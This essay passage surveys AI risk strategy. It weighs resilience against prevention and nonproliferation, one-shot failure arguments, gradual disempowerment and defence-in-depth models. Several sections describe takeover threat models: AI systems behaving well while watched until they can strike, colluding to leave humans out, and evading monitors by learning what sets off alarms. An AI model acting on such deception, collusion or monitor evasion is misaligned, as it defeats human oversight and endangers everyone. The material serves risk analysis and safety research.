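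Nielsen prefers to ask how vulnerable the world is. In 1900 the great powers could cause mayhem but not extinction. By 1960 they could plausibly threaten humanity's existence, but only by using a sizeable share of the world's resources. In 2026, he argues, biotechnology could plausibly let much smaller groups cause world-changing destruction. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) he had already observed that physics alone does not determine whether a cheap "recipe for ruin" exists. Whether a germ can cause a pandemic, for example, also depends on the immune systems it encounters. Resilience therefore matters to the argument, because people can change the conditions that make a recipe work.

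The case for resilience therefore rests on pessimism about knowledge and safeguards, but also on some optimism about defence. If people could make powerful bombs from glass and batteries, no building code would save the cities, while ordinary caution would be enough if no such dangers existed. Resilience is most useful between these extremes, and nobody knows where the real world lies. Nielsen himself thinks superintelligence would very likely find recipes for ruin. A reader who agrees, and who doubts that defences could keep up, has better reason to follow Bostrom or to oppose building superintelligence at all.

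### Narayanan and Kapoor against nonproliferation

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) reach a similar policy from almost the opposite starting point. They compare AI with earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which changed the economy slowly because organisations had to adapt. They regard catastrophe from misaligned AI as speculative and worry more about what people will do with AI.

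Their argument for resilience is about how to make policy when experts disagree and will probably go on disagreeing. They argue that estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe are not based on a record of similar events or on a precise model. They conclude that governments should prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them are wrong. Such policies include early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, technical expertise in government and support for a free press.

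But Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend, "cautiously", measures such as encouraging open models and making AI widely available for defence, though they acknowledge that these might make a superintelligent system harder to control. Such measures fail their own test, because releasing an uncontrollable system would do great harm if their view of AI is mistaken. They want governments to be ready to change course in that case, but nobody can recall an open model once it has been released.

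Nonproliferation means keeping dangerous AI capabilities out of most hands by restricting models, chips or knowledge. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) set out their objections to it most fully in a reply to Thompson, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They first object that nonproliferation relies on a single chokepoint. If someone finds a much cheaper way to train models, and society has built no other defences, the protection fails all at once. The 2025 essay adds that restrictions leave fewer suppliers, so more services share the same model and its flaws. Computer worms spread in the 2000s for a similar reason, because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows.

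Kapoor and Narayanan also expect the restrictions to keep growing. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium or another fissile material, which is hard to make, but many people know how to build AI systems. They say the most capable models are at most a few months ahead of those available to the public. A government determined to keep a capability scarce would have to restrict open models, then access to models on company servers, and perhaps the movements of researchers. Governments would face pressure to keep adding restrictions, but they might still be able to stop partway. Kapoor and Narayanan call export controls on chips a modest intervention and see some value in voluntary testing before release.

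Kapoor and Narayanan's remaining objection is that limits on what companies may release are unfair to developers and ordinary users, most of whom have harmed nobody. They call a measure more "extraordinary" the more it acts on predicted harm, restricts people who are not responsible for the harm and bypasses normal lawmaking. A more extraordinary measure needs a stronger justification.

Proponents of this argument cite history. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. Automated tools have also been better than any unaided human at finding software flaws for years. Anyone could download them, and defenders made good use of them.

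The comparison with these older tools is imperfect because they find flaws, while the open-weight model in the Firefox experiment described earlier also wrote working attacks. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that earlier transitions were painful, that teenagers brought down major websites, and that AI may upset the balance again. They think schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk and want public money spent on defending them, although they doubt that the US government is currently good at this kind of work.

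### The case for keeping some capabilities scarce

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the essay they were answering, Thompson praises their work and then asks what happens if it is wrong. An AI system that can write its own code might build a better system, which could then build a better one still. Thompson cites Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's estimate of a 60% chance that this will begin by 2028. Thompson writes that cars changed the world but "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses". If even developers can't foresee what a new model will be able to do, policymakers who wait for demonstrated harm may act too late.

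As Kapoor and Narayanan point out, Thompson does not say how far the restrictions should go. One case shows why this matters. The White House asked Anthropic not to widen access to Mythos, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. Officials seemed to fear that the model's hacking abilities would reach the wrong people. The request was quick and needed no new law, so it set no public standard that anyone could contest.

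*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives a much more detailed plan, which would treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need licences, inspectors would check the chips' locations against records, and software on the chips could switch them off if someone moved them to the wrong country. Developers would also protect their model weights from theft and screen users for malicious requests. The plan aims to stop terrorists and small rogue states. Hendrycks and colleagues think it implausible to keep secrets from a superpower.

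The plan partly answers the objection that AI has no physical bottleneck. Hendrycks and colleagues report a correlation of more than 95% between the computing power used and performance on standard tests across existing models, so controlling chips would limit who can train the best systems. It would do less to limit who can run a finished system, because running one takes far less computing power than training it. The plan also controls chips, weights and users separately, so it does not rely on a single chokepoint, but these controls are not independent. If one developer publishes the weights of a dangerous model, theft protection and user screening no longer restrict access to it, which is why Hendrycks and colleagues oppose publishing models that could help make weapons of mass destruction.

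They don't want to restrict everything. Their rule depends on the offence-defence balance, which is how much harm attackers can do with a technology compared with how well defenders can use it:

| Who gains more from the technology? | How bad could misuse be? | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders | Any level | Spread it widely |
| Attackers | Local harm | Open to debate |
| Attackers | Catastrophic | Limit its spread |

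Hendrycks and colleagues put engineered diseases and attacks on critical infrastructure in the last row. A virus multiplies while scientists are still working on a cure. Water and power systems may run unpatched software for years because nobody can shut them down for an update, and an attacker needs only one flaw the defenders missed. Narayanan and Kapoor, however, judged in 2025 that automated flaw-finding favours defenders. Both judgements can be right about different systems, since a browser that updates itself every few weeks is much easier to defend than a water plant whose software supplier has gone bankrupt.

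A technology can therefore move from one row to another. If the water plant replaces its old software, the same AI model becomes safer to release. Resilience work affects how much nonproliferation a society needs, and a rule based only on today's balance would not account for this.

### Defence without central control

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants to deliberately shift the balance from attack toward defense. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) argues that people should speed up technologies that are better for protecting than for attacking, and choose ones that do not give a central authority more power. He calls this strategy "decentralized and democratic differential defensive acceleration". Bostrom had proposed something like the first condition, but the second rules out Bostrom's freedom tag, a wearable surveillance device.

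Buterin argues that central authorities are often a source of danger themselves. He blames the World Health Organization for taking years to acknowledge that Covid spreads through the air. He also thinks armed forces are the most likely cause of an AI catastrophe, and governments usually exempt their own forces from safety rules.

He illustrates the alternative with a pandemic in 2042. Buildings already filter their air, pocket devices detect the new virus, and about 60% of people wear a mask when the device beeps and stay at home if they test positive. The outbreak dies out within two months. No single measure has to be perfect, because an epidemic shrinks once each case infects fewer than one person on average. Suppose each case would otherwise infect three people. Filters that halve transmission would reduce that to 1.5, and masks and isolation could then reduce it to 0.9 by preventing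 40% of the remaining infections.

Buterin says the most compelling criticism he has received is that there may not be enough time to build all this. If superintelligence is only a few years away, speeding up the good technologies is too slow, and somebody has to slow down the bad ones. He first proposes legal liability, which could extend to the owners of any equipment that an AI system hijacks, so that they have a reason to secure it. If that proved too weak, he would require industrial AI chips to get weekly signatures from three international bodies to keep running. By withholding the signatures, these bodies could cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two.

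Under time pressure, even d/acc includes prevention, though Buterin calls both measures temporary stopgaps because a laptop will probably match a supercomputer from about five years earlier. The signatures would apply to all the chips or none, so no country could exempt its own army. But bodies that could stop almost all industrial AI would have a great deal of central power.

Another problem is that companies invest too little in clean air and secure software, because these protect people who do not pay for them. Nielsen points out that neither Bostrom nor Buterin explains how to make protective technology profitable, and suggests studying a tax on AI companies for the harm their products cause. Some private money has come through the incubator Entrepreneur First, which started a programme for companies working on defensive technology, according to an 80,000 Hours podcast interview with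 Buterin.

### A hazard that can plan

The comparison with fire is weakest where the hazard has a plan. Suppose that a tenth of a city's buildings break the fire code. Most accidental fires will start in the other nine-tenths, and the code will limit them. An attacker who knows which buildings break the code will go straight to those. The same difference affects other defences:

| Defence | Against accidents | Against an attacker who plans |
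|---|---|---|
| Cleaner indoor air | Slows every airborne disease | Still slows them, but the attacker may use another route |
| Software with proved properties | Rules out some kinds of failure | Rules out some attacks, but the attacker may trick an employee |
| Monitoring | Picks up unusual events | The attacker may learn what sets off the alarm |
| Backup systems | Take over when the main system fails | The attacker may disable the backup first |

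Defences that work all the time, such as keeping the air clean, hold up better than those that must first recognise an attack. Societies survive arsonists and criminal hackers, who also plan, partly because these attackers have limited skill and time and the police catch some of them. AI could loosen those limits for people who misuse it. A capable AI system with harmful aims of its own might also behave well until it could strike many targets at once.

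Defenders would then need their own AI systems. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* examines a contest between hostile and defensive AI systems, both powerful enough to take over. It finds that several layers of defence are the most promising approach, but concludes that the balance between offence and defence is uncertain, so humanity might face an existential threat even if alignment were solved.

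Defence also fails if the AI systems behind it work against the people it is meant to protect. Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* (2025) answers a scenario in which superhuman AI brings either utopia or annihilation by 2030. One objection to his reliance on defensive technology is that, in such a scenario, the leading AI systems would work together and would also design the defences. They could fail to produce a crucial defence, or produce a poor version of it. Decentralised defence therefore needs several AI developers of similar strength whose systems do not share the same faults.

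Whether rival developers stay similarly capable depends on how fast AI improves. If every developer's capability doubles each year, one that is a year behind always has half the leader's capability. But if the growth rate itself rises, so that capability is proportional to 1/(time left before some date), the gap widens. Ten years before that date, the leader is only 1.1 times as capable as a rival one year behind. One year before, it is twice as capable, and about five weeks before, 11 times as capable. A small lead could then become decisive before anyone else's defences were ready.

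External alignment thus cannot replace aligning the models themselves, and Nielsen agrees that AI systems must not go rogue. The fire analogy supports extra protection against accidents and ordinary misuse, but it gives much less reason to think society could withstand a hostile system more capable than its defenders.

### What removable safeguards are worth

Societies also made matches safer. A safety match lights only on a specially treated surface, which prevents some accidents but would not stop an arsonist. Similarly, a safeguard that an expert can remove for a few hundred dollars may still stop people who lack the skill or persistence to remove it.

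Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people willing to cause mass destruction would cut the risk from an easily used weapon by only 5% or 10%. The effect is small because the number of attackers needed for a catastrophe is uncertain by several orders of magnitude, and halving the number of willing attackers lowers it by only 0.3 of an order of magnitude. If the number needed is equally likely to fall anywhere across three orders of magnitude, and catastrophe was otherwise almost certain, the risk falls by 0.3/3, or 10%. If the range is six orders of magnitude, the risk falls by 5%.

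On the same assumptions, a safeguard that stopped 99 of every 100 attackers would cut the risk by 67% or 33%. So a safeguard has to stop nearly every attacker to reduce the risk greatly, and its effect could disappear once someone publishes a version of the model without it.

Until then it gains time by lengthening what the policy researcher Helen Toner calls the adaptation buffer. Suppose a hospital needs nine months to replace its vulnerable software, and safeguards delay a dangerous capability by four months. If the hospital starts work at once, it is exposed for five months instead of nine. If it waits until the capability has spread, it is exposed for all nine. Nielsen's claim about speed also matters here. If alignment work made the capability arrive three months earlier, the net delay would be one month.

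Bostrom, Buterin, and Kapoor and Narayanan all see some value in delay. The harder question is who should have the capability in the meantime. If a developer shares it with only a few large technology companies, their products may be ready when the capability spreads, but a hospital will have had no chance to test its own systems.

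## Failures that leave nothing to recover, and survival without control

After hackers shut down a hospital, it can reopen, and its managers can learn from the attack. Some AI failures might kill everyone, leaving nobody to recover or learn from them. Others might leave people alive but with no say in what happens to them, and that outcome would meet the goal of a strategy aimed only at survival.

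### Only one chance

Suppose a society does something once a year that has a 10% chance of failure, and people learn enough from each failure they survive to halve that chance. The first failure cuts the risk to 5% and the second to 2.5%. But if the first failure kills everyone, the risk stays at 10% a year until that happens, and the society has only a 35% chance of lasting ten years. To improve those odds, people have to learn from something other than the failure itself.

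Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence is a case of this kind. An online supplement to the book, *A Closer Look at Before and After*, divides AI development into two periods. In the "before" period, AI systems are too weak to kill everyone or to resist correction, so researchers can test them and fix mistakes. In the "after" period, a system could kill everyone if it preferred to. Researchers must develop their alignment methods in the first period, and those methods must work in the second without having been fully tested.

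Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to making a co-worker, Bob, the mock dictator of a town to find out whether he could be trusted to rule a country. Bob may behave well because the townspeople are watching and can still refuse him the job. He can send the army to intimidate parliament only after the test is over. Researchers could try to trick an AI into believing it had a chance to take over, but an AI that falls for the trick is less capable than the ones they need to know about.

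The argument does not depend on fast progress. According to another supplement, *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, the book's fictional disaster deliberately involves AI systems not far beyond human ability. Yudkowsky and Soares also accept that alignment need not be perfect, since people who knew what they were doing could in principle design a system with some tolerance for error. But they think partial alignment is still likely to be catastrophic. A system that behaves well 95% of the time today may do so for reasons that no longer apply once it has more power, so its behaviour now does not imply a future that is 95% good.

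A society's backups and emergency plans would be useless if an AI failure disabled them first. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky gives the example of Viking 1, a NASA lander on Mars. Nobody could go there to repair it, so its engineers built it to accept software updates by radio. In November 1982, an update meant to protect its ageing battery accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could receive no further updates, and NASA never regained contact.

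Yudkowsky also gives the example of the Maginot Line, the fortifications France built along its borders from 1929. French planners expected a German army to need at least three days, and probably a week, to get through the Ardennes forest, which would give them time to move troops there. In 1940 the Germans came through before France could respond, and France fell. France regained its freedom four years later only because other countries were still fighting. If a failure reached every country, there would be no outside help.

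### What the argument leaves open

Having only one chance is not always alarming. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, points out in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024) that anyone who drinks from a new bottle of water is making a critical try, because they could not learn from a fatal poisoning. People still drink because poison is very unlikely. The argument therefore holds only if failure is also reasonably likely and researchers cannot learn enough from safer tests to avoid it. Astronauts landed on the moon at the first attempt after practising in conditions similar enough to the real landing.

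Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, has accused Yudkowsky of conflating two claims. In a passage quoted in the comments on *Irretrievability*, Christiano accepts that there may be one critical try, but denies that people can learn nothing from experiments before it. Yudkowsky calls this a caricature of his view, and says that earlier experience helps but doubts that it helps enough. His example is the Mars Observer, which NASA launched in 1992. NASA had flown other probes and knew the relevant physics exactly, but it lost contact three days before the probe was due to enter orbit. The likely cause was fuel vapour that had leaked and built up over 11 months in zero gravity, which no test on Earth had reproduced. Yudkowsky adds that AI developers understand their systems far less well than NASA understood space.

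The disagreement is about how well lessons from weak systems apply to strong ones. The space probes show that careful engineers can miss something on a first attempt, but not how often AI developers would. The argument does establish that a good record of recovering from smaller failures is weak evidence about a failure that would make recovery impossible.

### Krueger's call for a ban

Krueger (2026), a professor at the University of Montreal who founded the nonprofit Evitable, concludes from this that there should be an international ban on developing more powerful AI systems. Responding to a survey on how societies could become more resilient to AI, he objected that its questions seemed to assume that humans would continue to exist. Without a change of course, he expects AI to surpass human intelligence across the board in roughly five years, and he thinks human extinction or a complete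 loss of power could be more likely than not. All other resilience efforts, he writes, "are meaningless if humanity goes extinct". He thinks measures other than a ban could reduce the risk, but not to an acceptable level.

Backup generators and other resilience measures are useless if humanity goes extinct, but they still have value otherwise, and some might make extinction less likely. How much effort they deserve therefore depends on how likely extinction is and how much a ban would reduce that risk.

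Each side accuses the other of relying on a single plan. In a discussion of *A reply to MacAskill on "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, a critic of the philosopher William MacAskill argues that nobody can be more than 90% confident in every step of an optimistic plan, leaving at least a 10% chance of ruin. MacAskill's side replies that the book argues for something far stronger than a 10% risk, and that its own proposal comes closer to relying on a single plan. Even a 10% risk of extinction would justify a great deal of prevention, but not dropping everything else.

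Some people doubt that rival countries would ever agree to slow down. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), answers with a simple model of two countries racing to build superintelligence:

| What happens | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| Your country builds it first | 50% |
| The rival builds it first | 60% |
| Neither rushes | 10% |

If the rival rushes, your country has reason to rush too, because 50% is better than 60%. But if the rival holds back, rushing would raise the risk from 10% to 50%, and winning the race may not be worth that. If it isn't, each country prefers to wait as long as it trusts the other to wait. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, which is easier to solve than the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by cheating whatever the other does. But the numbers are illustrative, and a leader who does not believe in the extinction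 risk would rush anyway.

Waiting to build superintelligence has downsides too. About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year, and Carlsmith assumes a further 0.1% annual risk of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI. If safe superintelligence would end both, a year of delay would have to cut the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage points to be worthwhile, depending on how one weighs people alive today against future generations. Carlsmith thinks researchers could easily achieve this for several years, though perhaps not for decades, so his calculation supports a long pause better than a permanent ban.

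### Would there be warnings?

The Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak, who wrote *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, does not expect a single moment when AI becomes dangerous. He thinks capabilities will improve continuously but unevenly. He also thinks future systems will largely be scaled-up versions of current ones, so lessons from today's models will remain relevant.

A participant in the discussion of *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* develops this view with the example of Bob, arguing that in practice there would be many Bobs, who would start with short coding tasks and move up to managing teams and perhaps running a town or a province. To surprise everyone at the end, all of them would have to hide their intentions perfectly while making mistakes at everything else. The participant thinks people would more likely see increasingly large failures, so if it all ended badly,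 they would have "had many shots and missed them all".

Others reply that the last step, to a system that could take over, would still be different. An AI system that seeks power has good reason to behave until it can win, so researchers could stop every plot they caught and still miss one that a more capable system was hiding. Even if monitoring worked on weaker systems, researchers could not fully test it until a system was able to take over.

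Gradual progress therefore helps only if three conditions hold. First, harmful tendencies must become visible before they become fatal, which is more likely if some systems try to take over too early. One participant suggests that a system with only a 10% chance of success might try anyway, because it expects more capable rivals later. Second, the lessons from early failures must apply to more capable systems. Third, developers must fix the cause instead of training away the visible symptom, although the defender of gradual progress admits that people might "explain away" the failures. The AI incidents of 2026 are the kind of warning this view predicts, but they do not show that a more capable system would also give a warning.

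### Making takeover harder

How dangerous an AI system is also depends on the world around it. Barak's example is North Korea, which has more than 50 nuclear bombs. A country with those weapons might have ruled the world two hundred years ago, but North Korea today is poor and isolated because other countries are much stronger. Barak concludes that humanity could survive a superintelligence whose goal was to destroy it, as long as aligned systems had far more power. He therefore rejects Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis.

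Barak measures power roughly by the computing resources on each side. If defenders had 60 units and attackers had one, defenders would still lead 12 to 1 even if AI helped attackers five times as much as it helped defenders. But if a shared flaw turned half of the defending systems against people, the balance would become 30 to 31 even without that extra help. The size of the defenders' lead therefore matters less than whether their systems fail together.

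Carlsmith's 2024 essay separates four ways in which AI systems could be in a position to take over:

| Who could take over | What would have to happen | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| One system alone | It tries | Keep the rest of the world strong enough to stop any single system |
| Several systems together | They coordinate, and all try | Rely less on AI for defence, and keep the systems from coordinating |
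| Several systems separately, within a short time | Many seek power at once, for instance during a war | Very little, since cutting off communication is not enough |
| Several systems separately, over a long time | Failures build up faster than people correct them | Notice and correct each failure before the next |

Carlsmith thinks society should try to ensure that no single system can ever take over. But stopping a superintelligent hacker may require a superintelligent defender, so protection against one system can create a group of systems that could take over together. Society would depend less on AI defenders if it had tools whose properties people can check for themselves and strong defences that need no AI agents. Software with machine-checked proofs is an example of both.

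Yudkowsky answers that having several superintelligences police each other is also a plan that people get to try only once. He expects that systems nobody knows how to align would reach an agreement that left humans out. If he is right, more defenders would not help. Barak's reply assumes that most of the powerful systems are aligned, so it depends on prevention having largely worked.

Even if a hardened world could not stop every AI system, it would also give people more time to test systems safely and learn from their failures, because a takeover would require more capability. If capability doubled every year and better defences quadrupled the amount needed for a takeover, people would gain two years. After that, they would need still better defences or a halt to AI development.

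### How a ban could fail

Carlsmith supports restraint but lists many ways it could go wrong. Countries could secretly break an agreement, withdraw from it after a change of government, or never join. Enforcing it could lead to war between great powers, or give a few governments dangerous control over AI. If only cautious countries stopped, authoritarian ones might take the lead. A ban could also build up an "overhang" of progress that society would not have had time to adapt to when development resumed.

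A ban could still be useful despite these problems. Carlsmith thinks even limited or temporary restraint could make a significant difference. The objection counts against Krueger's priority only if a failed ban would leave people worse off than no ban, or if the effort would do more good elsewhere. Resilience would also have to help after the ban failed. If the ban's failure led straight to an uncontrollable superintelligence, neither strategy would leave anything to recover.

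Most breaches would probably be less final than that. If inspectors found a secret data centre while its models were still weak, governments could close it and improve their inspections. A ban would therefore need some resilience of its own to survive its first violations.

### When institutions no longer need people

Krueger also co-wrote the best-known account of gradual disempowerment, in which people lose control without any attack. In that paper, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that institutions serve people because people control them directly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because institutions cannot function without people. If AI systems do the work instead, institutions no longer need people, and people's direct control weakens.

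Companies replace workers with AI systems that are cheaper or better, and later let these systems make business decisions too. People who lose their wages also lose the power to strike and much of their influence as customers.

Culture changes as AI systems produce more of what people read and watch. Until now, songs and ideas have spread only if people made them and passed them on. AI-generated culture could spread without people doing either, and some of it might exploit human weaknesses.

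The state may also need people less. A government that taxes AI companies instead of wages, and uses AI officials and soldiers, depends much less on its citizens' consent. It might run efficiently and still hold elections, but it would have less reason to act on the results.

These changes can reinforce each other. Companies that no longer depend on human workers can use their money to influence laws, and the new laws may make it easier to replace more workers. This can happen even if every AI system does exactly what its company asks, so aligning every system with its user would not be enough to stop it.

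Survival could then be at risk. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one path in which people lose their jobs to AI and can no longer afford what they need to live.

The evidence for gradual disempowerment is an argument about incentives, illustrated by trends. A version of the work appeared at a major machine-learning conference in 2025 as a position paper, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, which argues for a view instead of reporting experiments. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences objects that Kulveit and colleagues include the feedback that makes matters worse but leave out the resistance that could slow or reverse the decline. People who believe AI threatens their livelihood may organise, and governments may change course.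 He finds it implausible that a society would slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, and he expects serious social conflict, perhaps even before the most advanced AI arrives.

Jedlička is probably right that the future will be less smooth than the model. But resistance works best while institutions still depend on the people who resist. A strike hurts an employer who needs workers, and a mutiny threatens a government that needs soldiers. The objection therefore depends on people acting while they still have this power. If they do, gradual change would give them more time to organise than a sudden takeover would.

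### Rule that nobody can change

People could also lose control of the future to other people. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a few years. People would then have to make many decisions that are hard to reverse, such as what rights digital minds have and who owns resources in space. One danger is that whoever controls superintelligence could take power. Another is lock-in, in which one set of values or rulers becomes permanent.

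Past dictatorships have been vulnerable because their soldiers could change sides and their leaders grew old and died. AI systems could remove the first weakness by replacing the soldiers, and could reduce the second by carrying out a dead ruler's instructions indefinitely.

Lock-in is a difficult case for resilience because a resilient society isn't necessarily a good one. A dictatorship that can resist, absorb and recover from shocks is harder to overthrow. If a dictator took control of the defences that had protected a free society from attack, they would protect the dictatorship from its own citizens. The case for resilience therefore has to address who controls the defences and whether citizens can remove those people from power.

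MacAskill's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, argues that avoiding disaster is only part of what matters. It distinguishes surviving from flourishing. Surviving means avoiding near-term catastrophes such as extinction or permanent disempowerment, while flourishing is how good the future is if people avoid them. Complete and permanent disempowerment would thus count as not surviving, even if everyone stayed alive.

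To illustrate the difference, MacAskill supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving and that, if it does, the future will be only 10% as good as the best one people could achieve. The expected value is then 0.8 × 10%, or 8% of the best possible. Guaranteeing survival would raise this to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Guaranteeing the best future if humanity survives would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Improving the future from 10% to 12.5% of the best would add as much expected value as guaranteeing survival.

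The result depends heavily on the 10% figure, which is a judgement rather than a measurement. If the chance of survival were only 50%, as Krueger's estimate suggests, flourishing would still offer nine times the gain of survival. If the future after survival were also half as good as it could be, the two gains would be equal. The calculation also leaves out how hard each kind of progress is. MacAskill says work on flourishing is probably less tractable, so he gives the two roughly the same priority.

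MacAskill proposes that society aim for "viatopia", a state from which people could find their way to a very good future, rather than settle on one ideal future now. Such a society would probably face little existential risk, hold many moral viewpoints, make decisions carefully and keep many options open. Viatopia is much closer to a resilient society than to a finished utopia, but it requires more than survival.

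### Can resilience include human control?

Control is easy to include in the definition of resilience, because a survivable society already has to keep control of its future, but it is harder to measure. Suppose a city lets AI systems run its water supply, and they repair faults so well that outages fall by half. By the usual measures, the city has become more resilient. But if its engineers have retired and nobody else understands the network, the city can no longer run the supply without the AI systems, and its service record may not show that loss.

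A better test would be whether people could take over again, how long that would take and how much it would cost. For the water supply, the city could practise running the network without AI for a day each year. It would also need the legal right to end the contract, and voters would need the power to make it do so. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* similarly describes gradual loss of control as a build-up of smaller disruptions that weaken society until some event triggers a catastrophe. Much of the response would have to come after the models are built, by managing how society adopts AI and making sure people can meet their needs.

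In this wider sense, resilience overlaps with prevention. Nobody can recover from a permanent loss of control, so a resilience strategy has to stop the loss from becoming permanent, which is a form of prevention. The two strategies still differ in what they try to stop. Prevention would mean training the city's AI system not to misbehave, or keeping it out of the waterworks altogether. Resilience would mean making sure that the engineers could take over if it misbehaved, whatever the cause. They could also take over from a system that had done nothing wrong if voters changed their minds.

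A company that keeps that ability by paying human staff to stay in practice will have higher costs than a rival that doesn't, and a country that keeps people in command of its army may fear reacting too slowly. Companies would probably need a common rule, and countries might need a treaty. A resilience strategy that included human control could then depend on international agreement as much as a ban would, although the agreement would cover how people use AI rather than who may build it.

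## Models of how prevention and resilience combine

Even where prevention and resilience overlap, a government has to divide a limited budget between them. It can use simple models to see which facts should change that division, but not to find out how dangerous AI is.

### Three layers of defence

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) splits the route to extinction into three steps. A catastrophe has to start, grow to a global scale, and then either kill everyone or leave survivors who never recover. The corresponding layers of defence are prevention, response and resilience. Here "resilience" means only humanity's ability to recover from a global catastrophe. The usual, wider sense also includes response, such as containing an epidemic, because response begins after prevention has failed.

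The probability of extinction is p = c × g × e, where c is the chance that a catastrophe starts, g is the chance that it becomes global once it has started, and e is the chance that a global catastrophe ends in extinction.

If, for illustration, c is 20%, g is 10% and e is 5%, the probability of extinction is their product, 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000. Halving any one of them lowers it to 1 in 2,000, although this means cutting c by 10 percentage points and e by only 2.5. Planners should therefore compare what each halving would cost and fund the cheapest first.

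Suppose the first halving costs $2 billion for e, $10 billion for g and $40 billion for c, and each further halving of the same factor costs three times as much as the last. A government with $18 billion should spend $8 billion halving e twice and $10 billion halving g once, which brings the risk down to 1 in 8,000. If it spent only on e, it could afford just two halvings, and the risk would be 1 in 4,000. The first halving of c should come sixth, after five cheaper ones. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore recommend spreading a large budget over all three layers, but a small budget may run out before it reaches the most expensive one. They also warn against spending on a factor close to 100%. If a large asteroid hits the Earth, the catastrophe will almost certainly be global, so money is better spent on deflecting asteroids and securing food.

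The model counts only extinction, so it understates the value of prevention to anyone who also cares about catastrophes that kill millions of people without ending humanity. Halving c also halves the number of those catastrophes, while halving e does nothing for their victims. The model also leaves out permanent loss of control. People on a remote island might survive an AI takeover, but their survival would not restore human control.

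### When the layers fail together

The formula follows from the rules of probability, but it gives misleading results when people estimate its three factors from different kinds of disaster and then multiply them. For example, a survival estimate based on epidemics would not account for an attacker that searches for people in shelters. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use the term "agency risk" for a threat from someone or something that deliberately tries to reach everybody and can anticipate their plans for survival. One of their examples is an AI agent that kills people to stop them from interfering with its goals.

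Suppose that one catastrophe in 20 comes from such an adversary. The figures in this table are again invented:

| Source of the catastrophe | It starts | It becomes global | It kills everyone | Extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents and ordinary attacks | 19% | 10% | 5% | 0.095% |
| An adversary that plans ahead | 1% | 80% | 50% | 0.4% |

The total extinction risk is about 0.5%, five times the earlier figure, although catastrophes are no more frequent. The adversary starts 5% of them and accounts for about 80% of the risk. Halving the 1% chance of a catastrophe started by the adversary would cut the total risk by 40%, compared with roughly a tenth for halving the 19% chance of other catastrophes. So even if resilience were the best use of money against nearly every kind of catastrophe, prevention could still deserve funding first if it targeted the one kind that defeats the later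 layers of defence.

Layers can also fail together without an adversary. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail one time in 10 billion. If they are perfectly correlated, all ten fail 10% of the time, which is worse than a single technique that fails 1% of the time.

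In reality, layers probably fail sometimes independently and sometimes together. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a shared flaw defeats every layer at once, and that otherwise each layer fails independently 10% of the time.

| Number of layers | All fail, if independent | All fail, with the shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10.9% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 1.0% |

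After the third layer, more layers of the same kind add almost no protection. The money would do more good spent on finding the shared flaw or on one defence without it.

Dung and Mai looked for shared weaknesses by checking seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them, such as sudden jumps in capability, early deception by the model and collusion between AI systems. Three cheap techniques fit easily into the way companies train models today: training on human ratings, training on AI ratings, and having a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. They share five weaknesses. A better pair would be debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, and representation engineering, which adjusts a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. Dung and Mai judge that the only weakness these two clearly share is that a model may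 behave well in training but apply what it learned dangerously in new situations. Six of the seven techniques have that weakness. These are the judgements of two researchers, who call their analysis exploratory, and nobody has tested most of these combinations.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) considers a company that uses similar AI models to write its code, defend it and test it. If the models share a blind spot, the first introduces a flaw, the second overlooks it and the third never tests for it. The paper cites evidence that models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable, and that a model acting as a judge favours models that resemble it. If so, better AI could strengthen each of these three layers while making them less independent.

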